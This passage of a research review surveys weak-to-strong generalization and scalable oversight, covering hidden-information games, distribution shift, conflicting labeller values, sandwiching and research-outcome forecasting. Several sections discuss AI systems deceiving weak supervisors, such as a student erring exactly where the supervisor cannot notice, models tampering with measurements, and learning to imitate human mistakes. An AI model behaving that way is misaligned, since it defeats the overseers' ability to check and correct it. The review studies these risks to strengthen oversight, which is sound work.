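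The training also affected behaviour outside the shopping task. On a benchmark that tests for made-up claims, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings scored 0.50. This is some evidence that a small artificial task can be informative about honesty elsewhere if it includes hidden information.

### Games with concealed pieces

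Many games hide information. In Fog of War chess, players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents the first program that plays it better than any human. In the board game Stratego, players can't see which of their opponent's pieces is which, and the pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that beat the game's most decorated player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

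These programs can't label positions as easily as Stockfish does. Sokota and colleagues point out that the right move in chess is simply the one that leads to the position with the highest value. With hidden information, a move's value also depends on what the players would have done in other situations, because that affects what each can infer. Zhang and Sandholm add that a strong player has to randomize its moves to some extent, or opponents will learn to exploit it. A test that accepted only one move would penalize a model for making other moves that are part of a good strategy.

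Researchers could instead score models by games won or by their answers to factual questions, such as which piece is on a given square. The players may not know the answer, but the program running the game stores it. Sokota and colleagues used such answers to train the part of their system that guesses the opponent's pieces.

In ordinary play, each side hides information from the other. A test of oversight would need to hide it from the supervisor but not from the student. For example, the supervisor could see only one player's view while the student saw the whole board, and both could answer questions such as whether a given piece is under attack. The supervisor would make mistakes like those in the example of the 100 pieces of work, but the researchers would still have exact answers. Neither team ran a test like this, because both were trying to build strong players.

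The party game Mafia is closer to honesty. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) had language models play it with five villagers and one secret Mafia member, whom the villagers had to identify through discussion. Everyone's role is recorded, so the villagers' verdict can be checked. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but skill as a villager rose faster with general ability than skill as Mafia did. This is encouraging for oversight, although the study used only one arrangement of players and didn't train models on weak labels.

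Giving the supervisor a little more information doesn't always help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI system that can act or defer to a human who may switch it off. Both want the same outcome, but they may know different things. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI always has reason to defer. Otherwise, telling the human more can make the AI defer less. So researchers who test a method with the whole board visible and then with half of it visible can't assume that the result for three quarters would fall in between.

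### When the rules change

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* instead trained a weak image model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, a student trained naively on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

They also used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from different times. Naive PGR averaged 1.8% on these three datasets, compared with about 61% (calculated from the paper's scores) on ordinary photographs without a shift. Some of that difference may come from the datasets themselves, but the same tendency appeared in text. When the reviews came from new reviewers, naive PGR for one pair of models fell from 52.6% to 30.4%, even though the student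 had more training data.

The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student trains first on the examples where they all agree, then on the rest while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually ends up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, even without correct labels to identify it. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised average PGR on the shifted images from 1.8% to 16.1%, so most of the performance gap remained. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random seeds, and changing the weights can't help if all the supervisors mislabel a new situation in the same way.

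These tests change the images or texts but not the correct labels, so a blurred photograph of a zebra should still be labelled "zebra". Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to changing the criterion itself, because the weak models learn from comparisons of helpfulness and then label comparisons of harmlessness. In that experiment, PGR was 21.8% with the naive method and 58.9% with RAVEN, compared with 23.3% and 52.8% without the shift.

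These results don't show that changing the criterion does no damage, because the student had three times as much training data in the shifted setting. The paper also lists the same win rate for the weak model in both settings (59.82%), which is surprising if one weak model had learned about harmlessness and the other only about helpfulness.

On judgement tasks, the standard can change from case to case. Information about a lethal dose may help a nurse and harm someone in crisis. A supervisor who has learned to judge one context may apply the wrong standard in another.

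The problem is harder still when the student's own actions change the task. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 pieces of work look good, and 15 of those are bad. If the student learns to make 20 of the bad-looking pieces look good without improving them, 50 look good and 35 of those are bad. The share of wrong labels rises from 15% to 35%, although the supervisor is as skilled and sees as much as before. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

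Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this when AI agents do alignment research. As agents design more elaborate experiments, people will find their work harder to judge, and training for human approval will leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Eventually, they think, agents will propose their own research paradigms and metrics, and people would then judge the agents partly by standards the agents had invented. In chess, a strong move can also lead to a position that a weak player understands less well, but the definition of checkmate stays the same.

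Researchers can easily change the rules of a game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new betting games by randomizing the cards, betting order, rounds and other rules. Its generator accepted 2,000 of the 12,351 games it sampled. *GENSTRAT* is for testing strategic reasoning, but researchers could use such a generator to train a supervisor under one set of rules and have it label positions under another. Standards for honest reporting often shift without anyone writing down the new ones, so for a realistic test, researchers wouldn't tell the supervisor that the rules had changed.

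A game could also let the student influence the evidence, for instance by choosing which squares the supervisor sees. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets for a related problem, in which a result can look good on every measurement and still be bad. Its trusted examples deliberately include no tampering, because labeling tampering correctly would require a further measurement, and the researchers want methods that work even if an AI system can fool that one too. A game whose students can manipulate the evidence should probably also leave manipulation out of its trusted examples, even though its designers would know all the answers.

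### When people want different things

Chess players want opposite results but agree on what a win is, whereas readers of a research report can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how good it is.

Suppose 100 people compare a complete report with a short one. Sixty care more about completeness and 40 about brevity. If the majority decides the label, the complete report is labeled "better" and the other 40 people are counted as wrong, although none of them misjudged anything. Asking 10,000 people would make the label more stable but no more correct. The label also doesn't show whether the vote was 60 to 40 or unanimous, and a student that answers "it depends on the reader" gets no credit.

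Majority labels can even contradict each other. Suppose three readers rank three reports:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values completeness | A | B | C |
| Values brevity | B | C | A |
| Values confidentiality | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer report A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. A student that ranks the reports consistently can match at most two of the three majority labels, so it is marked wrong on at least one, however well it understands the readers. An engine that gives every chess position a single score can't produce labels like these.

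Some of the errors that Burns and colleagues counted on the ChatGPT preferences may have been disagreements of this kind.

Goals can also conflict within a single training run. An assistant meant to be helpful and harmless sometimes can't fully be both. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ask what a strong student gives up when it has to learn a second goal. They worry that the student will behave well where the weak supervisor can tell good behavior from bad, and badly where the supervisor can't.

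A weak model supervised the student on harmlessness. In one version, the student also trained on correct labels for helpfulness. In another, the training directly rewarded it for predictions that leaned towards the harmful answer. The baseline for both was a student trained on the weak harmlessness labels alone.

A model counts as knowing an answer if a copy trained on correct labels gives that answer a probability of at least 75%. New errors are the comparisons that the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. The *deception score* is the share of these new errors where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 30 are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

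In the first set of experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose as the difference in ability between the two models grew. In most cases the student still beat its supervisor on harmlessness, so a positive PGR does not rule out this problem. PGR depends on how many errors the student makes, not on whether the supervisor could notice them.

The name "deception score" suggests more than the experiment shows. If 20% of the questions are ones only the strong model knows the answer to, random errors would give a score of about 0.2. Yang and colleagues checked for this with one weak model and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, so random errors don't explain the whole pattern.

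But another explanation involves no intent to deceive. Where the weak model doesn't know the answer, its labels are less reliable, so the student learns the right answer less firmly and a competing goal can overturn it more easily. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity when they look for deception without a second goal. Comparing students with and without the second goal controls for answers the student never learned, but perhaps not for those it learned only weakly.

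They also tried keeping only the labels that were correct and confident, but this didn't reduce the deception score. This suggests that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. However, the filter removes the cases that the supervisor labels wrongly or without confidence, so the student still gets little training on them.

Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size lowered the deception score, though the problem remained substantial. It also improved the student's accuracy on harmlessness, so its failure on the ChatGPT preferences doesn't extend to all preference data.

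A chess version of conflicting values could give different supervisors different goals. One might want to win as quickly as possible and another to win while losing the fewest pieces. A program could compute good moves for each goal, or for any mixture of the two. The supervisors would disagree even though each was right by its own standard, and researchers could see whether the student had learned both views or only the majority's.

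### Restoring one property at a time

Chess has no hidden information, changing standards or conflicting values, but researchers can add each one to a game separately and keep everything else the same.

In a game, researchers could measure PGR with the whole board visible, then hide some of the pieces from the supervisor and measure it again. Since they would still know the right answers, they could attribute the change to the missing pieces. They can't isolate the cause this way in natural tasks. If a training method fails on judging research reports, the cause could be experimental runs the reports left out, a change in the field's standards or a disagreement about what makes a report good.

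Existing work covers parts of this programme:

| Property removed | Closest experiment | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | Shopping advice with exact values (Liang and colleagues) | A weaker supervisor and a strong ceiling |
| Fixed rules | Image, text and preference labels under shift (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*) | A change of criterion with exact answers and equal amounts of data |
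| One agreed objective | Harmlessness with a competing goal (Yang and colleagues) | Exact answers, and supervisors who disagree with each other |

None of these experiments measures PGR in the same game before and after removing a single property. A first test could reuse the Lichess puzzles and Stockfish, but leave some of the pieces out of the supervisor's prompt.

Testing the properties one at a time could miss problems that arise only in combination, so researchers would also have to remove two at once. For example, an agent with a competing goal has a reason to conceal bad work, which hidden information makes possible. A method might cope with either condition alone but fail when both are present.

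## What the student already knows and whom it imitates

Results also depend on the student, especially on what it learned about the task in pretraining and how easily it can learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes. Both can differ between chess and honesty, even if the supervisor is equally accurate in each.

### Drawing out a concept

Weak labels are meant to draw out a concept that the strong model already represents, so results depend on how *salient* that concept is. Burns and colleagues measured salience with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels got 72% right, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels got 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe with correct ones, the probe got 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the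 right answers easier to read from the activations.

Sometimes a model can be trained without being given any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model to search for a consistent set of labels. The search starts from a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both being marked correct. On school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

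The method was no more accurate than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. This was because nothing the model had learned about good poems linked their quality to mentioning the sun.

The most prominent concept may also be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. The researchers picked one solution at random and either had a character in the prompt agree with it, added punctuation to it, or changed its tense. The character's agreement was the most prominent of these features and hurt performance the most. With statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. With comments from a news site,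 they picked up toxicity. It may therefore be easier to elicit a model's concept of some kinds of harm than its concept of truth.

To rely more heavily on salience, EleutherAI used a trained student to relabel the data, trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels, and repeated the process. This didn't consistently improve results. EleutherAI points out that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever is most salient to it, whether or not that is related to the task.

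### Two reasons for caution about present results

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. Either could make present results too optimistic.

The first difference is *imitation*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on people's judgments may learn to predict those judgments, mistakes included. Today's student models have had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

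The second is *pretraining leakage*. If a student's pretraining data includes science forums, it probably includes questions like those in SciQ, along with people's answers. A superhuman model may have knowledge that nobody has written down, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit with weak labels.

### How easily students copy mistakes

One way to measure imitation is to count how often the student and its supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions, a student that is always right agrees with it on exactly 60. A student that agrees with it on 75 must share at least 15 of its mistakes.

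In all three domains of the 2023 study, naive students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students shared some of the supervisors' mistakes. But larger students agreed less, and on the language tasks the drop was especially clear where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to fit the supervisors' labels.

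However, the language questions have only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. Larger students might share fewer of their supervisors' mistakes because they know more, not because the mistakes are harder for them to learn. Chess could separate these explanations, because a student can miss the best move without choosing its supervisor's move. For chess, the study reports only overall agreement between student and supervisor, which also fell as students grew larger.

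The early fall in accuracy on the preference data is clearer evidence of imitation. The student was apparently learning what kinds of mistakes its supervisor makes. It was still seeing each example for the first time, so it couldn't have been repeating memorized labels.

In an experiment in the study's appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could copy its supervisor's mistakes. Both were linear classifiers using features that a medium-sized model computes for SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of these features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

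They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random errors but not the supervisor's own.

In the most extreme version, copying was trivial because every prompt ended with the supervisor's opinion ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") and a request for the student's view. The questions, labels and students were otherwise the same.

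| Training method | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's opinion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

If a future model could predict its supervisor's answer almost perfectly, it would be in nearly the same position as a model that sees the answer in its prompt, even though its own prompt wouldn't include it.

Imitation can also affect how confident a student is. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's only to the extent that the two models disagree. A student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too, which matters for any method that uses confidence to find bad labels.

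### A student that had never seen a class label

Burns and colleagues used image classification to test weak supervision without pretraining leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO models, which learn to represent images without labels and so had never seen the names of the categories they had to recognize.

AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the models' representations. They tested the classifier on another 10,000 images.

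| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model acquired without seeing examples of the right answers. This is good evidence that the 2023 results don't depend entirely on leakage.

The experiment with AlexNet and DINO doesn't address imitation. A linear classifier on a fixed representation can learn AlexNet's mistakes only to a limited extent, and DINO had not been trained to predict AlexNet's labels. People can also easily recognize the objects in these photographs, so the knowledge wasn't superhuman.

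### Chess can mislead in both directions

Language models are trained on far more text about honesty and harm than about chess tactics. That text includes court cases, apologies, product reviews and arguments about who lied to whom. If a concept's salience to the student matters most, chess results could understate how well weak supervision works on honesty and harm.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues provide some support for this. They used labels produced without human supervision to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained using Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. What the model had already learned about good and safe replies was apparently quite easy to draw out. However, the scores came from another reward model,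 so they wouldn't reveal mistakes that the two reward models share.

Familiarity with a subject doesn't guarantee a good result. The student models in the 2023 experiments had surely been trained on a great deal of text about what makes a reply helpful, yet they did worst on the ChatGPT preference task. Generative finetuning improved their results, so the relevant concepts may not have been salient enough in the form the task required.

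The same reading also teaches a model what people believe, what they overlook and which excuses they accept. This makes human mistakes about honesty easier to copy than a small model's chess blunders, because hardly anyone writes about the moves Qwen3-0.6B would play. In this respect, chess results could overstate how well weak supervision will work on honesty and harm.

Using AI models as supervisors may not prevent students from repeating their supervisors' mistakes. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes are becoming more similar as their capabilities increase, and training them to follow instructions strengthens the trend. A student that already tends to make the same mistakes as its supervisor is less likely to correct them.

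Researchers could study how models imitate people in chess by using beginners as supervisors. They could pretrain one model on many games by beginners and another on the same number of games by strong players, then train both on beginners' answers to puzzles. If the first model copied more blunders, the difference would measure how much harm comes from familiarity with the supervisors' play. The 2023 models had little chance to learn how beginners play, because their pretraining data left out games by weaker players.

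### When a student can correct its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which a student corrects wrong labels. In their example, a crude rule labels a film review "positive" if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", and "negative" if the reverse is true. Reviews with neither word get no label.

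A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, including its mistakes, but one that represents meaning may be unable to. Suppose the rule labels a positive review "negative" because it contains the phrase "a horrible villain, brilliantly played". The rule labels many other reviews with nearly the same meaning correctly. If the student gives similar reviews the same answer, it can't match the wrong label without contradicting many correct ones.

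This requires three things:

1. For each correct answer, the supervisor labels fewer than half of the cases wrongly.
2. The student usually gives the same answer to neighbouring cases, such as paraphrases of one review.
3. Correctly and wrongly labelled cases are often neighbours. The researchers call this *expansion* and measure it with a number *c*. If *c* is 0.8, a large set containing half of the correctly labelled cases must have at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours.

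If the student always treats neighbours alike and fits the weak labels reasonably well, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of wrong labels. For negative reviews, α was 11%, *c* was 0.848, and the student disagreed with 12% of the labels. The bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) ≈ 0.09, already below the rule's 11% error. A tighter version of the theorem gives 5%.

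| Reviews | Wrong weak labels | Expansion *c* | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected more than half of the error on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, where expansion was lower. The same student and the same kind of rule gave opposite results within one dataset. (The values of *c* are estimates, because finding the exact minimum is impractical.)

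In another theoretical analysis, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that the improvement can be very large in simple two-layer networks. In one setting, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's about a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

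Theories often assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can outperform its teacher without these advantages, when both use the same kind of linear regression. Depending on how many fresh examples the teacher labels, the student can keep more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse.

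### The same labels can help or hurt

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that equally accurate supervisors can differ in how useful their labels are, because the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In two cases they describe, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

Another of their examples is simple enough to work through. Each input consists of three coin tosses, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Now consider two possible truths:

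| Correct answer | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |

In the first case, the student loses something the supervisor had right, while in the second it loses part of the supervisor's error. A limited number of correct labels can show whether the training helped, but no amount of unlabelled data can, because the inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both cases.

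The proofs cover linear learners and squared error, not the ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. But they help explain why success on chess is, by itself, weak evidence about honesty. A student may avoid a small model's blunders and still copy a person's misjudgements, even if both supervisors are equally accurate.

### Where plain fine-tuning falls short

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about naive training. They treat a language model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, such as a persona. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept, with mistakes, to a strong model that knows more but doesn't yet use that concept.

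One of their experiments aimed to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, had the style but got facts wrong. For example, it said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After being fine-tuned on such answers, GPT-3.5 also talked like a pirate. But when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it said it would help and gave none, although it could do this easily before fine-tuning.

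Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues model fine-tuning as a compromise between the weak labels and the original strong model. If η is the weight on staying close to the original, the expected error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η/(1 + η))² × original model's squared bias

plus a third term that is never negative. If both squared biases are 1, the first two terms add up to at least 0.5 for every choice of η. More data doesn't remove this error, because both sources are wrong in a consistent way. If the weak labels contain only random noise, fine-tuning can still reach the right answer, but it needs more data than it would with correct labels.

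The researchers propose *refinement* instead. The untrained strong model sees several of the weak model's answers in its prompt and then answers a new question. It copies the style of the examples but takes the facts from its own knowledge, so it names Paul Newman in pirate language. They then fine-tune the strong model on these new answers. This can work only if the strong model can already produce what they want. In their theory, the target has to be a mixture of concepts the model already has.

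Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement generally leaves some error however much data there is, because the model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. They also describe an idealized method that avoids this by separating the concepts in the strong model's answers, finding the one that the weak answers match best, and training only on strong answers that use it.

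A simple experiment with GPT-4o-mini used two personas, one wanted and one unwanted. Naive training reduced accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the wanted persona. Sorting the strong model's answers into clusters and training on the cluster closest to the weak answers preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. This works only if the weak version of the desired concept resembles that concept more than any other.

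### Chess, preferences and honesty against these conditions

These theories make different assumptions, but they suggest three questions to ask about any task.

| Question | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the student already have the concept? | Partly | Probably | Probably, at least for familiar topics |
| Do wrong labels have many correctly labelled neighbours? | Doubtful for the weakest teachers | For careless mistakes, yes | Not where every similar case fools the supervisor |
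| Are the supervisor's mistakes hard to predict? | Probably | Less so if people are the supervisors | Probably not if people are the supervisors |

The chess teachers in *Trust Functions* don't meet the first condition of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, because they find the right move in far fewer than half of the test puzzles. Their students improved anyway, so the condition isn't necessary for improvement. The Qwen3 teacher's filtered labels would easily satisfy it. Expansion is harder to judge, because positions that look alike may need different moves. For example, moving one pawn by a square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. A student would therefore have to group positions by tactical pattern.

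Chat replies have more natural neighbours, meaning similar replies that deserve the same label. A clear explanation usually remains clear when paraphrased, so a student can correct an occasional careless label by comparing it with the labels on similar replies. This comparison doesn't correct a labeller's general preference for long replies, because paraphrases of a long, empty reply are usually long and empty too, and so get the same wrong label.

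This difficulty is more serious for honesty. If a research report gives the best training run and omits the other 39, a supervisor who doesn't know about them will probably accept the report, and will accept any paraphrase with the same omission. All these versions then get the wrong label, so the student has no similar, correctly labelled examples among them to correct the error.

Matching concepts wouldn't solve this either, because the supervisor's labels fit a human simulator at least as well as an honest model. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where a typical reader would be fooled but the labeler knows the truth.

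## Judgement tasks whose answers are known

Some tests call for judgement but still have answers to score against, which places them between games and real oversight. Bad surgical advice may convince most readers, but a surgeon can recognise it. A finished experiment has a known result, even if people expected a different one. A benchmark for deception has a scoring rule, although somebody had to choose it. Each of these tests shares some properties with chess but lacks others.

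| Testbed | Exact correctness | Full observability | Fixed rules | One agreed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-graded tasks | Dropped: experts' verdicts replace it | Kept, unless researchers limit what non-experts can read | Kept | Kept, if the experts share a standard |
| Results of finished research | Nearly kept: reruns vary | Dropped: the forecaster can't see the result | Partly dropped: methods change after the training data end | Kept: a chosen measure of success |
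| Safety benchmarks | Kept: the scoring rule decides | Partly dropped: answers don't directly show a model's beliefs | Partly dropped: another benchmark has another rule | Kept: the score |

### Non-experts supervise and experts score

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching* in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from experts or their writing. Once they are satisfied, experts score the outcome and compare it with what the model does under expert supervision. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They can't be sure they have succeeded, but doctors can check afterwards.

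The non-experts correspond to the weak supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment, the model supervised by experts to the strong ceiling, and the experts' verdicts to the ground truth.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first small experiment of this kind at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it. One group answered MMLU exam questions, and the other answered questions about a 5,000-word story with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

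| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, working with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts, but only 40% of the gap between the model and experts. The second figure is more relevant to oversight, because people could have matched the model by copying it.

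The experiment was easier than real oversight in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The questions already had answers, so no experts took part and each response could be marked right or wrong. Each task's results come from only four people, because the researchers left out a fifth person who did better unaided than the model and so wasn't a weak supervisor. Even under these easier conditions, when the group's combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

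### Checking a model and trusting it more

The improvement may not have come from good supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

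Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 65% right whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy gives

30 + 0.65 × 70 = 75.5

That is ten points better than the model, although the person has never found a mistake by examining the model's answers. The advantage disappears once the model has all the information the person has.

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options per question. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% if they had copied its answers.

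Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is promising because those are the cases where oversight matters, though the analysis was exploratory.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Their accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

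People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who expects the model to be right may confirm one detail of its answer and take that as support for the conclusion. A separate group of ten people, who never saw an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer did harm.

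If a developer used these people's judgements as labels, the labels would share many of the model's mistakes. The researchers could see the problem because experts had verified the answers. Both studies used models that are now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people might trust it more.

Two-option questions leave out much of what makes a research report hard to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to open-ended work. A user wants software but can't fully specify what it should do or reliably check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and an expert judges how closely it matches what the user wanted. The task has no exactly correct answer, but it still has a single objective, which is to match one user's intention.

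### Predicting the results of finished research

Bowkis and colleagues recommend expert-graded tasks as a stand-in for fuzzy, hard-to-supervise work. They also suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data end, because researchers know how those projects turned out but the model can't have read about it. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from partway through a project and see how well it continues the work. They could also have non-experts work on the solved problem with the agent's help, and compare ways of reviewing the agent's work. Weaker models whose training data end earlier are convenient for these tests, because more research has been completed since.

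Most experiments so far test the narrower skill of predicting a result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported that models predicted neuroscience results better than experts did.

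Predicting which research idea will work is closer to judging research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this fine-tuning did no better than guessing. On 45 difficult pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) showed that fine-tuned models with only 8 billion parameters can beat frontier models at this kind of comparison.

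However, published results are a selected sample. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, half of them work, and they publish 40 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. A forecaster who always predicts success is right on 80% of the published ideas and 50% of all the ideas. Comparing two methods from one paper has a similar weakness, because the paper's own method usually wins. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this and found that their system did about equally well whether or not the newer idea had won. On 35 unpublished ideas, its accuracy was 63.6%. The drop from 77% could come from selection, the small sample or differences between the ideas.

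Researchers can avoid the problem by running every experiment themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Half were meant to improve the program's score, and half were meant to lower it while still seeming plausible. The researchers tested every change. Five recent models then predicted the new score from a description of the change and its code.

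The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time and accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow a simple bell-curve model, picking the idea with the best forecast gives on average √0.49 = 70% of the gain from picking the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so a good record on one research problem is weak evidence of accuracy on the next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 2,600 experimental records and found that giving a model relevant research knowledge can improve its ranking of ideas more than switching to another model.

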